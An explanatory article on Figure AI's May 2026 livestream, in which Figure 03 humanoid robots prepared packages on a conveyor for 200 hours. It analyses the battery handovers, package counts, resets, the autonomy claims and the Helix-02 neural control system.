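# Figure AI's May 2026 livestream of humanoid robots sorting packages

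## The company, the robot and the sorting job

From 13 to 21 May 2026, Figure AI, a robotics company in San Jose, California, livestreamed its humanoid robots handling small packages at a conveyor belt. A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms, two legs and hands, and is meant to work in places designed for people. The company had planned a single eight-hour shift, but the stream ran for 200 hours, during which three robots took turns and processed 249,560 packages, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. Figure's founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, said there had been no failures. The company also said the robots had worked autonomously, each controlled by an onboard neural network with no person steering. The significance of these claims depends on what Figure means by "failure" and "autonomous", and on how much of a parcel centre's work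 the robots did.

### Figure AI and the Figure 03

Adcock founded the company, usually called Figure, in 2022. His background was in business rather than robotics. According to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), he had co-founded the recruitment marketplace Vettery in 2013 and the electric air taxi maker Archer Aviation in 2018, and he hired Figure's engineers from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple. Figure (2025) describes its products as "autonomous general-purpose humanoid robots", and its investors valued it at $39 billion in September 2025.

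The robot in the livestream was the Figure 03, or F.03, the company's third humanoid. Figure unveiled it in October 2025, and it was still the current model in early December 2026. Figure lists a height of 5 feet 8 inches (about 173 cm), a weight of 61 kg, a payload of 20 kg and a speed of 1.2 metres per second.

Figure designed the robot primarily for the home rather than for sorting packages. It has washable textiles in place of hard outer parts, foam over the places where a joint could pinch a finger, and a body 9% lighter than the previous model's. Figure argued that a robot able to cope with the disorder of a house could also do a wide range of paid work. Several of the changes are also relevant to sorting packages. The actuators, the motor units that drive the joints, can move twice as fast as before, which Figure says allows quicker picking and placing. The new cameras each have twice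 the frame rate, a quarter of the delay and a 60% wider field of view.

Each hand has five fingers and a camera in the palm, so the robot can still see an object when its arm or the object itself blocks the head cameras. Soft fingertips spread the contact over a larger area. A sensor in each fingertip can detect a force as small as three grams, about the weight of a paperclip, which Figure says lets the control system tell a firm grip from one that is about to slip. The company says the new hands are better at holding objects such as deformable plastic bags. All of these details come from Figure.

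The battery shaped the livestream more than any other component. It sits in the torso and stores 2.3 kilowatt-hours, enough for five hours "at peak performance" according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, or an average draw of 460 watts. heise online puts the runtime at about four hours. The robot recharges by stepping onto a stand that wirelessly sends up to 2 kilowatts to coils in its feet. A full charge therefore takes at least about 70 minutes, and probably more, since some energy is lost as heat and batteries usually charge more slowly as they fill.

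By either estimate of battery life, one robot cannot work at a belt for a full eight-hour shift. Two robots can cover the shift by alternating, and a third provides some reserve. The run therefore depended on the handover, when one robot leaves the belt and another takes its place. The handover is also the only part of the job where legs are useful, because the belt brings the packages to the robot, but the robot has to go to the charger.

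### Where the job sits in a parcel centre

Small packages reach a parcel centre in bulk and leave in groups, each bound for one area. In a large centre a machine groups them, but somebody first has to put them on it one at a time. The trade calls this step induction. The US Postal Service's Small Package Sorting System, for example, has five induction stations, where employees feed packages in, and 196 bins, where they come out, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Small Package Sorting System Performance* (2020).

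Each parcel is scanned before it goes to a bin. Some centres use small mobile robots instead of a fixed sorter to carry the parcels, but the order is the same. In the layout that *Idle Time Optimization for Target Assignment and Path Finding in Sortation Centers* (2019) describes, a worker or a machine scans each parcel's barcode at a station to determine its bin. A bin usually collects parcels for one group of addresses, such as a ZIP code, according to *Bin Assignment and Decentralized Path Planning for Multi-Robot Parcel Sorting* (2023).

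In the livestream, Figure's robots prepared packages for scanning. A robot had to find the barcode, pick the package up and set it down with the barcode underneath. Figure had taken up the task by February 2025 with an earlier model, and *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes it as moving packages from one conveyor to another while turning the shipping label so that a scanner can read it. Figure and the press call this sorting, although strictly speaking the robots prepared packages for sorting, since nothing they did depended on where a package was going. The belt was at Figure's headquarters, not in a working parcel centre, as Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* noted.

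A scanner on one side of the belt can read only that side of the package, so the label has to face it. The required side varies between sorting lines. In Figure's task the barcode faces down, while the Postal Service's machine needs the address facing up. At a centre in Columbus, Ohio, the USPS Office of Inspector General saw employees placing packages without the template that shows the right position. It warned that bad placement can cause sorting problems further down the line or even shut the system down.

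Some centres don't need packages turned so that the barcode faces the scanner. JD Logistics, the delivery arm of the Chinese retailer JD.com, uses a scanner that reads a barcode on any face of a passing parcel, according to *Effective Online 3D Bin Packing with Lookahead Parcels* (2026). On such a line, a robot would only have to pick packages out of the flow and set them down one at a time. The skill shown in May 2026 is therefore fully useful only where the scanner covers one side and nobody has found it worthwhile to cover more.

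### Why bags and envelopes are harder than boxes

Rigid boxes are easier to handle than plastic mailing bags, which the industry calls poly bags. A box has flat faces, its label lies in one plane, and the whole box moves when a hand turns one edge. Poly bags fold and crumple, which makes them harder to grasp and their labels harder to find. Weight matters much less. The Postal Service's small-package machine takes items of up to 20 pounds (9 kg), according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Small Package Sorting System Performance and Functionality*. That limit is less than half the Figure 03's payload.

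*Vision Based Picking System for Automatic Express Package Dispatching* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an industrial arm that did a job very close to Figure's: lifting one package from an overlapping group, checking for a barcode, and turning the package over if the code did not face up. Bags posed a problem that boxes do not, because a gripper that closes on the middle of a bag may strike contents that no camera can see. The team wrote a filter that kept only grasps near the corners. For flat envelopes, they switched to a suction cup.

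The suction cup succeeded almost every time and the gripper about 90% of the time. Most failures happened when a bag slipped out and fell on the way. Four bags took around fifty seconds, or more than twelve seconds each. The percentages are rough because the tests were small, with four items on a table and bags and envelopes kept apart. They still give an idea of where later systems started, and of how much a one-in-ten failure rate would matter on a continuously moving belt.

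Figure's robots have no suction cup and must handle every type of package with the same pair of hands. *Scaling Helix*, which the company published in June 2025, describes several techniques that the control network learned from human demonstrations. The robot flicks a soft bag to flip it and pinches a flat mailer by its edge. If a label lies across a wrinkle, the robot pats the plastic flat first, because a wrinkle can make a barcode unreadable even when it faces the scanner. The packages also arrive on a moving conveyor in no fixed order, so the robot has to time each grasp and correct it when the package shifts.

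### What the job leaves out

The most obvious task missing from the robots' job is routing, which the scan and the sorter handle. The robots in the livestream also didn't have to unload trucks or containers, or replace full bins. Figure's descriptions of the task cover picking, turning and placing packages, but don't mention clearing jams, repacking torn bags or handling labels that no scanner can read.

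Such interruptions are a normal part of the work. In Indianapolis, the USPS Office of Inspector General found smooth packages sliding back down a sloping belt and employees pushing them up again with a makeshift metal pole. The centre had bought rougher belts to solve the problem but left them in storage for two years. A person at an induction station can walk over and help, but a robot that can turn a package over may not be able to do the same.

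The Postal Service expects each machine to process 4,500 packages an hour, an average of one every four seconds at each of its five stations. It also expects 385 packages per hour of employee time. These two targets imply nearly twelve people for each five-station machine, so much of the labour presumably goes into work other than feeding. In the 2019 fiscal year, the machines fell 6% short of the first target and 28% short of the second. The auditors blamed badly placed packages, but also idle stations and absent supervisors, which faster workers would not have fixed.

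### Autonomy, teleoperation, failures and errors

A robot performs a task autonomously when its own control system turns sensor data into movements and no person steers it. In Figure's robots, that system is Helix-02, a set of neural networks. Engineers call a trained network of this kind a policy. Autonomy in this sense applies to a particular task over a particular period. A robot can still be autonomous if people trained its policy, built the belt and supplied the packages.

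A robot that needs no steering might still need someone to pick it up, restart it or put a stuck package back within reach. In *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, Figure described its demonstrations as "fully autonomous, not teleoperated", and said that the longest one also involved no resets and no human intervention. This second claim is stronger and needs separate evidence.

Teleoperation is when a person controls a robot remotely, through a headset, gloves or some other interface. It is a normal part of developing robots like these. To teach the package task, Figure had teleoperators perform it through the robot, discarded the slow and failed attempts, and trained the policy on the rest. So the fact that the company employs teleoperators is not evidence that they controlled the robots in May 2026. The dispute over the livestream is only about who or what moved the arms during the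 stream.

Figure counts an event as a "failure" only if it stops the robots from continuing the task. A single mishandled package, such as one dropped or placed with the barcode not facing down, is an error. heise online could therefore report without contradiction that the robots had no failures in 200 hours but sometimes dropped a package on the floor or put one down badly.

It makes sense to count failures per hour of operation and errors per package, and a good rate for one is little evidence of a good rate for the other. As a hypothetical example, if the robots had made an error on one package in a hundred, the run would have had about 2,500 errors and still zero failures.

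### Why a long uncut run was unusual

Until 2026 the public knew humanoid robots mainly from short videos, many of which showed them jumping, dancing or doing yoga. Figure complained that most such robots replay movements planned in advance and fail when an object shifts. In January 2026 it responded with a film of a robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher, performing 61 actions in four minutes without a break. Figure believed this was the longest and most complex task that a humanoid had completed autonomously. Its livestream four months later ran for 200 hours.

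The dishwasher task was long because it required many different actions in the right order, and an early mistake could have spoiled what came after. The package task repeats a cycle of a few seconds. Each package is a fresh start, so the difficulty is in keeping going as batteries run down, joints warm up and rare awkward packages arrive. A four-minute film is too short to test this, however intricate the task it shows.

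A short film can also leave out failed attempts. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure gave no error rates with the dishwasher video and did not disclose how many attempts the footage took. A company that films twenty attempts and publishes the best one shows that its robot can do the task, but not how often it succeeds. In a continuous live broadcast, the company can't pick the best attempt, and viewers can count the dropped packages and time the pauses. But they would not see a person controlling the robot from another room.

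Short demonstration clips still drew suspicion after the livestream. In November 2026 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid, said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, and gave the example of a robot that could no longer find an apple once someone had moved the table. Modern Robotics reported that Adcock replied within days with a 41-second film of a Figure 03 finding the apple after a person had moved the table.

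## The livestream from 13 to 21 May 2026

### From an eight-hour challenge to 200 hours

The livestream was Figure's answer to a public challenge. Scott Walter, who co-founded the simulation company Deneb Robotics in 1985, argued that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could work a full shift without human intervention. Adcock replied, "We already do this every day at Figure." When pressed for proof, he wrote that he was texting the film crew and would stream the next day, according to RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026). Glitchwire's *Figure's F.03 humanoids run 24 hours without a failure* (2026) notes that Walter had also asked for the robots to work at human speed.

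Earlier demonstrations had lasted one hour, according to Glitchwire. The one-hour run probably dates from June 2025, when Figure said its control system was approaching human speed at the package task. Unlike an hour-long film, the new test had to include the handover and the walk to the charger.

Adcock had already claimed much longer runs. In 2025 the company reported 20 continuous hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina, although RoboHorizon found few details on how autonomous the robots had been. In February 2026 he said that Figure's robots now worked day and night, including weekends, without supervision, according to RoboHorizon's *Figure's Humanoid Robots Now Work 24/7, Never Calling in Sick* (2026). The livestream let outsiders watch such a run.

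The livestream began on Wednesday 13 May at about ten in the morning in California, judging by the time stamps in Timm's *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)* (2026), a viewer's notes posted to a robotics mailing list. Adcock put human speed at about three seconds per package, or 9,600 packages in eight hours. The robots reached about 10,000 after seven hours and 44 minutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?*. The newspaper credits the total to one robot, Gary. This is very unlikely, because the time is well beyond the robot's battery life, and both the time and the package count fit the stream as a whole.

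The robots had met the original goal by the first evening, and Figure kept them running. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reported a plan to try for 24 hours, while heise online gives the first extension as 20 hours. The robots had sorted over 22,000 packages after 17 hours, according to *Figure AI's Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* (Ticong, 2026). On 14 May, with the run past 24 hours, Adcock wrote that the company had decided to keep going after a first day with no failures. "This is uncharted territory," he added. He also expected the robots to fail eventually: "statistically we probably will at some point."

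The phrase "uncharted territory" is hard to reconcile with the February announcement. If robots had been working around the clock for three months, a 24-hour run should have been routine. The February claim may have meant only that the work continued, with faulty robots replaced as necessary, while the May claim meant a full day without a failure. The earlier robots may also have done different or easier work. Neither claim included enough detail to tell.

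Figure's target for the run kept changing. At 30 hours, Figure reported more than 38,000 packages and no downtime, according to *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (Jungco, 2026). On Friday 15 May, Adcock told Bloomberg that the robots had worked for around 50 hours without intervention, in an interview The Star published as *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run*. By about 72 hours, Figure planned to continue until a robot physically broke down, according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI's humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours*. After more than 110 hours, the company was still promising to run until "robot failure", according to The Rundown Robotics' *Figure's humanoid bingewatch is still ongoing*.

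The stream ended at 200 hours with no failure reported. Figure seems to have stopped at a round number instead of following its plan to continue until a breakdown. The run therefore gives a minimum for how long this group of robots could keep the belt supplied, but doesn't show when they would have failed.

The dates support a run of 200 hours, which would have lasted from 10 a.m. on 13 May to about 6 p.m. on 21 May. If Figure had paused its count of the hours for long periods, the stream would have ended on a later day.

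### What the counts add up to

Reporters took their package totals from Figure's counter or from Adcock. The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* collected several of these totals from other outlets. Dividing the elapsed time by each total gives the average seconds per package.

| Hours since the start | Packages reported | Seconds per package | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
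| about 17 | over 22,000 | 2.78 | Ticong |
| 24 | over 28,000 | 3.09 | Jungco |
| about 24 | over 30,000 | 2.88 | Humanoid Guide |
| about 26 | 33,137 | 2.82 | The Machine Herald |
| 30 | over 38,000 | 2.84 | Jungco |
| about 50 | close to 60,000 | 3.00 | The Star |
| about 72 | 88,000 | 2.95 | OODA Loop |
| 81 | 101,391 | 2.88 | The Machine Herald |
| over 110 | over 140,000 | 2.83 | The Rundown Robotics |
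| 200 | 249,560 | 2.89 | heise online |

Most of the variation comes from rounding. The two totals for the first 24 hours are 28,000 and "over 30,000". If the robots had placed only 28,000 packages by then, they would have needed to place one every 1.4 seconds for the next two hours to reach 33,137, far faster than over any other period. At the usual pace, they would have passed 28,000 after about 22 hours and had nearly 31,000 after 24. The lower number was probably a slightly old reading of the counter, and "over 30,000" is closer to the truth. Adcock's "close to 60,000" at around 50 hours also looks approximate, since the average pace for the whole run gives about 62,400.

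The three exact totals give averages of 2.82 seconds per package over the first 26 hours, 2.90 over the next 55 and 2.89 over the last 119. The small difference after the first day may not be real, because a half-hour error in "about 26 hours" would explain most of it. The robots clearly did not get slower as the week went on. Worn fingertips, hot joints or a gradual software fault might have lowered the pace, but the average for the last five days shows no sign of this.

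These averages include all the time on the clock, including handovers, resets and failed grasps, so the robot's normal cycle must have been somewhat shorter than 2.89 seconds. The average for the whole run is close to the 2.83 seconds that heise online gives for the robot in a ten-hour contest with an intern.

The counter was Figure's own, and nobody outside the company audited it. Timm, who watched on the first day, thought it was undercounting if anything. Viewers could easily have checked it by counting the packages in ten minutes of video, which should be about 208 at the average pace. The total is probably about right, because a large exaggeration would have been risky with so many people watching. It counts every package placed, including those the robots placed badly.

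### How one robot relieved another

One robot worked at the belt at a time while two others stood on chargers in the background. According to Adcock, the working robot signals for a replacement when its battery runs low, steps away so that another can take over, and walks to a wireless charger. Asia Business Daily describes one such change on the first day, when Gary slowly stepped back, Frank took over the sorting, and Gary walked to the charging station.

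According to RoboHorizon's account from February, the charged robot leaves its stand before the one low on battery arrives, which frees a place to charge. The replacement is already working by the time the other robot has settled on the stand. Figure therefore doesn't need a spare charger, but the two robots must walk past each other without colliding and coordinate which of them has the job.

The belt may still have gone unattended for a few moments at each change. Adcock spoke of "almost no downtime", which suggests the gaps were short, and they would have had little effect on the total. A one-minute gap at each change would have taken up 0.4% of the run with a change every four hours (about 50 changes), or 1.7% with a change every hour (about 200).

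Accounts differ on how often the robots changed places. Adcock told Bloomberg that the system ran on four-hour battery cycles, which fits the published estimates of battery life. But Timm reported on the first day that each shift lasted one hour. He suggested that the battery might last only an hour when the robot was that active, or that the robot might need to cool down.

The first of these is unlikely. To empty the battery in an hour, the robot would have to draw an average of 2.3 kilowatts, as much as a large electric heater and five times what Figure's own runtime implies. Cooling is more plausible, since motors can overheat long before a battery is empty. Figure may also have changed the robots early on the first day to keep plenty of charge in reserve, then lengthened the shifts. That would fit both Timm's observation and Adcock's statement two days later, but there is no direct evidence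 for it.

The number of handovers affects how well the stream tested the procedure. Fifty successful handovers would be good evidence that it works under these conditions. Two hundred would be stronger evidence, because a rare fault would be less likely to go unseen.

### How many robots one belt needs

The minimum number of robots depends on how long each one can work and how long it takes to charge. If each robot works for W hours and then needs C hours away from the belt, the others must cover those C hours between them, at W hours each. With N robots, (N − 1) × W must therefore be at least C, so N must be at least 1 + C/W.

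A full charge takes about 1.15 hours, so N, the number of robots per belt, must be at least 1.29 if a robot works four hours per charge and 1.23 if it works five. N must be a whole number, so each belt needs two robots in either case.

Shorter shifts don't change this result as long as the battery lasts four hours. A robot that leaves after one hour has used a quarter of its charge and can replace it in about 17 minutes, so the ratio of charging time to working time stays the same, apart from the extra walking. Charging alone would require a third robot only if an hour's work emptied the battery, because N would then have to be at least 2.15. A cooling period of more than an hour after each one-hour shift would also require a third robot.

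Otherwise, the third robot was a reserve that let work continue if one robot developed a fault while another was still charging. This arrangement left the robots idle much of the time. When three robots share one belt equally, each works eight hours a day, the length of a normal human shift. On four-hour cycles, each would spend eight hours away from the belt after every turn and need little more than one of those hours to charge.

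A larger site could use its robots more efficiently by sharing them between belts. Ten belts with four-hour shifts would need about 13 robots by the same calculation, plus some spares, compared with 30 if each belt had its own team of three. This assumes that the robots can stagger their charging and that the walks are short. Figure's stream did not test sharing because it had only one belt.

### At least five robots took part

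Reports disagree about how many robots there were. Most early articles say three and name them as Bob, Frank and Gary. An article in heise online, published after the livestream ended, also says three but names them as Bob, Jim and Rose. Jungco describes Rose as a fourth robot that joined the others, and The Rundown Robotics lists all five names. Most likely, three robots shared the belt at any one time and Figure replaced some of them during the week. The Machine Herald also concluded that the robots were rotated.

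Timm saw one of these replacements on the afternoon of 14 May, when Rose took over from Frank, but could find no explanation for it. If the three robots had shared the work equally, Frank had probably spent only about ten hours at the belt by then. If each name tag stayed with one robot, and heise online's three names are those of the final team, Gary had also gone by the end and only Bob remained of the first three.

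The group shared the 200 hours of work, including whatever spare robots Figure had available. Three robots taking equal turns would each have worked for about 67 hours, and with five the average falls to 40. No robot came close to working 200 hours. A customer who bought exactly three could not assume the same result without knowing why Frank left.

### Resets and the walk to maintenance

Adcock said that Helix-02 triggers an automatic reset if a robot gets stuck or if the policy goes "out of distribution", meaning that the robot is in a situation too different from its training for the policy to handle well. He told viewers to expect occasional resets during the stream.

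In *I'm Watching a Humanoid Robot Sort Packages*, James Pain (2026) wrote that the robot often misjudged the distance and closed its hand about an inch short of a package. After five or six failed attempts in a row, it raised its arms to chest height, repositioned its feet, and started again. When packages lay in an unusual arrangement, Pain saw it waver between them until one moved or the robot reset. Asia Business Daily also reported pauses when boxes were stacked or misaligned.

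Returning to a familiar posture is a sensible way to recover, because it moves the robot's arms out of the awkward position where it got stuck and gives it a slightly different view of the packages. But a reset doesn't move the packages, so if they have jammed on the chute, the robot may face the same problem again.

Pain thought that someone off camera was using what looked like a broom handle to nudge packages down the chute when the robot was stuck. He was not certain, and this does not appear in any other account of the stream. If he was right, the claim of no intervention would be false, but Adcock's claim of no teleoperation could still be true, because the person was moving packages and not the robot.

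If a reset can't fix a hardware or software problem, the robot is supposed to leave the belt and walk to maintenance while another takes over, according to Adcock. In February he had described a separate triage area for such robots, with replacements coming from elsewhere in the building. A robot that couldn't walk, for example because of a broken knee or a failed computer, would stay where it was and might block its replacement.

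It is unclear whether any robot used this procedure during the stream. Frank's departure might have been an example, or Figure might have wanted to inspect the robot or try another. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run* rightly points out that for a warehouse operator, keeping the work moving often matters more than one perfect cycle. But the operator would also need to know how often robots leave for repair, how long they are away and who repairs them. Figure did not publish this information with the package count.

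### The same packages going round

The robots probably sorted the same packages repeatedly. According to Humanoid Guide, the investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship told Business Insider that the conveyor was a large loop that carried the packages back past the robots. Timm had independently guessed that the belt returned packages to the hopper. Both accounts come from outside Figure, but a loop is the obvious way to build such a test. Without one, the company would have needed to bring in and remove about 30,000 packages a day.

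The belt stood at Figure's headquarters, which Humanoid Guide places in San Jose and The Machine Herald, following Humanoids Daily, places in nearby Sunnyvale. The city does not affect the result, but mistaking the headquarters for a customer's warehouse would be a more serious error. Readers might make that error after seeing Asia Business Daily's reference to a "logistics site" or OODA Loop's mistaken statement that the robots put packages into "the correct bins".

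The robots placed packages 249,560 times, but on a loop the number of different packages could be far smaller. Figure did not disclose that number. If the loop held 500 packages, for instance, each would have gone round about 500 times. Coors-Blankenship therefore saw the run as a test of reliability rather than a realistic measure of how much a busy centre could process. Karim Virani, a member of another hobbyist list, largely agreed in a reply to Messerschmidt's *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)* (2026). He called the run "just a repeatability test" but also found it impressive.

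Repetition is still a demanding test for the hardware, because the motors, fingertips and batteries wear just as much whether a package is new or has come round before. The policy also could not replay one fixed movement for each package, because packages land in different positions and overlap in different ways. Bags may even become harder to handle as they crumple and their labels wear.

The loop is a much weaker test of how well the robots handle varied packages. A parcel centre receives packages that its workers have never seen, including some that are torn, leaking, unusually heavy or impossible to scan. The loop contains only packages that somebody put into it, and any that caused repeated trouble could be taken out, leaving the robots with an easier set for the rest of the week. There is no report that Figure did this, but the package count would not reveal it.

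A loop also keeps the supply of packages steady. In the livestream there was almost always another package to pick up, so the average of 2.89 seconds is close to the fastest the robots could work at the time. In a working centre, trucks arrive in waves, and a station may have too many packages for an hour and then too few. The same robots would sometimes have to wait, so they would sort fewer packages a day even at the same speed.

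Mistakes had few consequences, too. A package with its label facing the wrong way could come round again, whereas in a real centre it might go unread and need a person to handle it. Packages that fell off the belt, however, left the loop. Pain's impression was that about one in a hundred fell, which would mean roughly 12 an hour. Unless the loop held a very large stock, someone must have been putting packages back.

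## How Helix-02 controls the robot

Helix-02, which Figure introduced in January 2026, controlled the robots in the livestream. It consists of three neural networks that work at different speeds. System 2, the slowest, passes its results to System 1, which passes its own results to System 0, the fastest. Figure has explained the general design in some detail but has published much less about the version that sorted packages in May 2026.

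### Three layers at three speeds

System 2 interprets the scene and sets the goal. It is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, so it can connect an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" with what the cameras show. It outputs a list of numbers that encodes the goal for System 1. According to Figure, System 2 doesn't have to plan footsteps or coordinate the arms and legs.

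System 1 turns the goal into movement. It combines the camera images with signals from the fingertips and joints, and 200 times a second it sets a target for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers. The original Helix of February 2025 controlled only the upper body.

System 0 moves the joints towards those targets and keeps the robot upright. For example, when the robot reaches for a package, its weight shifts forward, and its legs and torso have to compensate. System 0 makes these adjustments 1,000 times a second.

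| Layer | Receives | Produces | Updates per second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | camera images, the robot's posture, instructions in words | an encoded goal | 7 to 9 (in 2025) | 7 billion (in 2025) |
| System 1 | head and palm cameras, fingertip sensors, joint signals, the goal | targets for every joint | 200 | 80 million (in 2025) |
| System 0 | joint signals, the body's motion, the targets | motor commands | 1,000 | 10 million |

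Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The values marked "in 2025" come from Figure's *Helix*, which described the original system. Figure gave no new sizes for these two layers when it introduced Helix-02. The sizes have probably changed, since Figure had already enlarged part of System 1 by June 2025.

The layers exist because large networks are slow. System 2 has seven billion parameters and can recognise a wide range of objects, but at seven to nine updates a second it may react too late when a bag starts to slide out of the hand. System 1 is much smaller and makes 22 to 29 adjustments for each update from System 2. The two run on separate processors and don't wait for each other. System 2 keeps replacing the encoded goal, and System 1 uses the latest one. Because that goal is always slightly out of date, Figure trained them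 with the same delay.

At the livestream's average of 2.89 seconds per package, System 1 would have set new joint targets about 580 times per package, and System 0 would have sent about 2,900 sets of motor commands. System 2 probably had little to do, because the goal was the same for every package. Both of Figure's 2025 posts about the package task describe improvements to System 1 only, so System 1 probably accounts for most of the robot's skill at sorting packages.

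Two graphics processors in the robot's torso run its neural networks and need no external connection, according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the iPhone one moment* (2026), a summary of an interview with Adcock. The robot can therefore keep working if its network connection fails, but it may still have had an outside connection during the livestream.

### Learning from people's demonstrations

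In imitation learning, people perform a task and a network learns to reproduce what they did. For the original Helix, teleoperators spent about 500 hours in total guiding robots through many different tasks. The recordings paired the sensor data at each moment with the operator's movement. In training, the network predicts the movement from the sensor data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to bring the prediction closer to the operator's actual movement. A separate vision-language model labelled each clip with an instruction that could have led to the action, so that Helix could learn to connect words with movements.

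A network can learn habits in this way without anyone writing them as rules. For the package task, Figure said it added a few recordings in which a person held out a hand for a package, and that the robot learned to give the package to the person instead of putting it on the conveyor.

A network trained by imitation learning is least reliable in situations missing from the demonstrations. A small mistake can leave the robot in a position that no operator demonstrated, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Recordings of people recovering from problems help prevent this. When Figure removed failed attempts from its package data, it deliberately kept recordings in which an operator corrected a problem caused by chance rather than by the operator's own mistake.

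Helix-02's earlier demonstrations and the 200-hour sorting run also relied on training data collected where the robots would operate, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese report from September 2026. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, says the same of Figure's earlier logistics work. Both reports cover Figure's launch of Helix 2.5, a later version that the company tested in unfamiliar homes, so they probably rely on the same company statement.

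If the account is right, the policy had trained on this belt or one very like it, and perhaps on some of the same packages. The run would still be autonomous, but this limits what a customer can infer from it. A sorting centre with a different chute, lighting or mix of packages might have to collect its own demonstrations before the robots could work as well there.

### Learning balance in simulation

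Figure trained System 0 differently, starting with more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. It converted the recordings to fit the robot's joints, since a robot and a person have different proportions. System 0 then practised following these movements in a computer simulation through reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions, receives a score and gradually changes to score higher. The network learned skills such as walking, crouching and reaching by tracking human motion while keeping the simulated robot balanced, so Figure didn't write a separate scoring rule for each skill.

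More than 200,000 copies of the simulation ran in parallel. If each had run only as fast as real life, one hour of training would have given the network almost 23 years of practice. Training in simulation also avoids the repairs that a 61 kg robot may need after falling over in a laboratory.

A simulation never matches reality exactly, so a network that practises on one simulated floor with one set of perfect motors may rely on details that are slightly wrong and fall over on a real floor. Domain randomization reduces this risk by varying the conditions from one copy of the simulation to the next. Engineers typically change properties such as friction, the weight of body parts and the strength of the motors. A network that copes with all these variations is more likely to cope with the real robot, which is like one more variation. Figure says it used the method extensively but doesn't list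 what it varied.

Packages are harder to simulate than the robot's own body. Figure knows the size and weight of every part of its robot, but a half-filled plastic bag can fold in many different ways. Figure said the package task is difficult to reproduce in simulation partly because packages vary in size, shape, weight and stiffness. This helps explain why the company relied on human demonstrations for handling packages and on simulation for balance.

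According to Figure, System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. The line count reflects how much work went into the old controller, but measuring the improvement would require comparing how often robots fell or stumbled under each controller. Figure published no such comparison with the announcement.

### One package from the chute to the belt

System 1 turns sensor data directly into joint targets. It may not divide the job into separate steps, since none of Figure's descriptions mentions separate programs for finding the label, grasping the package, turning it and putting it down. Most of what the company has documented comes from June 2025, when the older Figure 02 did the job. It is reasonable to infer that it also applies to the livestream, because the task was the same.

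To find a package's label, the 2025 system used two cameras to judge depth and a memory module that combined several recent video frames. The module let the robot turn a package back to an angle where the label had been briefly visible, and kept it from checking the same side twice. Figure has documented all of this for the Figure 02. The Figure 03's palm cameras may also help, but their role in sorting is a guess. The robot probably doesn't read the barcode, because it only needs to find which side the label is on.

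**Choosing a grasp.** Figure documented in 2025 that the policy adapts its grip to the type of package. The company has also shown the robot pushing one package along with one hand while reaching for the next with the other. It has not documented how the policy chooses between several packages within reach. The original Helix was trained to minimise the average difference between its movements and the operators', and networks trained this way can produce a movement partway between two good options. That might explain why James Pain, watching the livestream, saw the robot waver between packages and sometimes close its hand short of one. But this behaviour could have other causes, such as a poor estimate of distance, and Figure may have changed the training method since.

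One movement may not turn a package's label face down. Figure described sequences of several small rotations, guided by the images in memory. The livestream showed robots turning packages in various ways. The Financial News' *Coupang Part-Time Jobs May All Disappear* (2026) stated that the robot called Gary used vision to judge which side had the barcode and touch sensors to grasp and flip the package. This is plausible, since Helix-02 receives both kinds of signal, but viewers can't tell from the footage how much the robot relied on each.

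The Figure 02 measured the forces it applied to its surroundings, and when setting down a package, the policy learned to pause the downward movement once the package touched the conveyor. This prevents the robot from pressing hard enough to damage the package or push itself off balance. The Figure 03's fingertip sensors should detect contact more directly, but Figure hasn't described how the sorting policy used them.

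System 1 produces movements in short sequences and checks the sensors after each one. Long sequences make the robot react late, but the early policy could lose track of what it was doing when the sequences were short. In 2025, Figure gave the policy a record of the recent positions of the hands, head and torso, which let it plan more often and correct a missed grasp halfway through the movement. Figure has documented these corrections for packages that shift and grasps that miss, but it has not described any way for the robot to retrieve a package that has fallen to the floor.

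The robot may also fail to detect some of its errors. Figure lists cameras, fingertip sensors and joint signals as inputs to System 1, but no signal from a barcode scanner. Unless Figure added that signal for sorting, the policy would carry on as normal after placing a package whose label the scanner couldn't read. A sorting centre would need another way to catch that package.

### The dishwasher film

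In January 2026, Figure's main evidence for Helix-02 was a four-minute film in which a robot unloaded a dishwasher, carried the dishes across a full-sized kitchen, stacked them in cupboards, then reloaded the dishwasher and started it. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. The robot performed 61 actions, about one every four seconds, and Figure said it recovered from its own errors.

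The film is good evidence that the robot can walk and handle objects at the same time. Many older robots use separate controllers for the two, so they walk, stop, steady themselves and then reach. A sorting robot needs to do both at once less often, mainly when it moves between the belt and the charger.

The film is weaker evidence of reliability because the number of attempts is unknown. If each action succeeded 95% of the time and any mistake ruined the take, the robot would complete all 61 actions in about one in 23 attempts. At 99% per action, it would succeed in just over half. Recovering from mistakes would improve these odds, but a robot at either level of skill could produce a single successful film.

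The Decoder also noted that the dishes were plastic and that it was unclear how the robot would perform in a different kitchen. Later reports that Figure collected training data on site suggest that the robot had been trained in this one.

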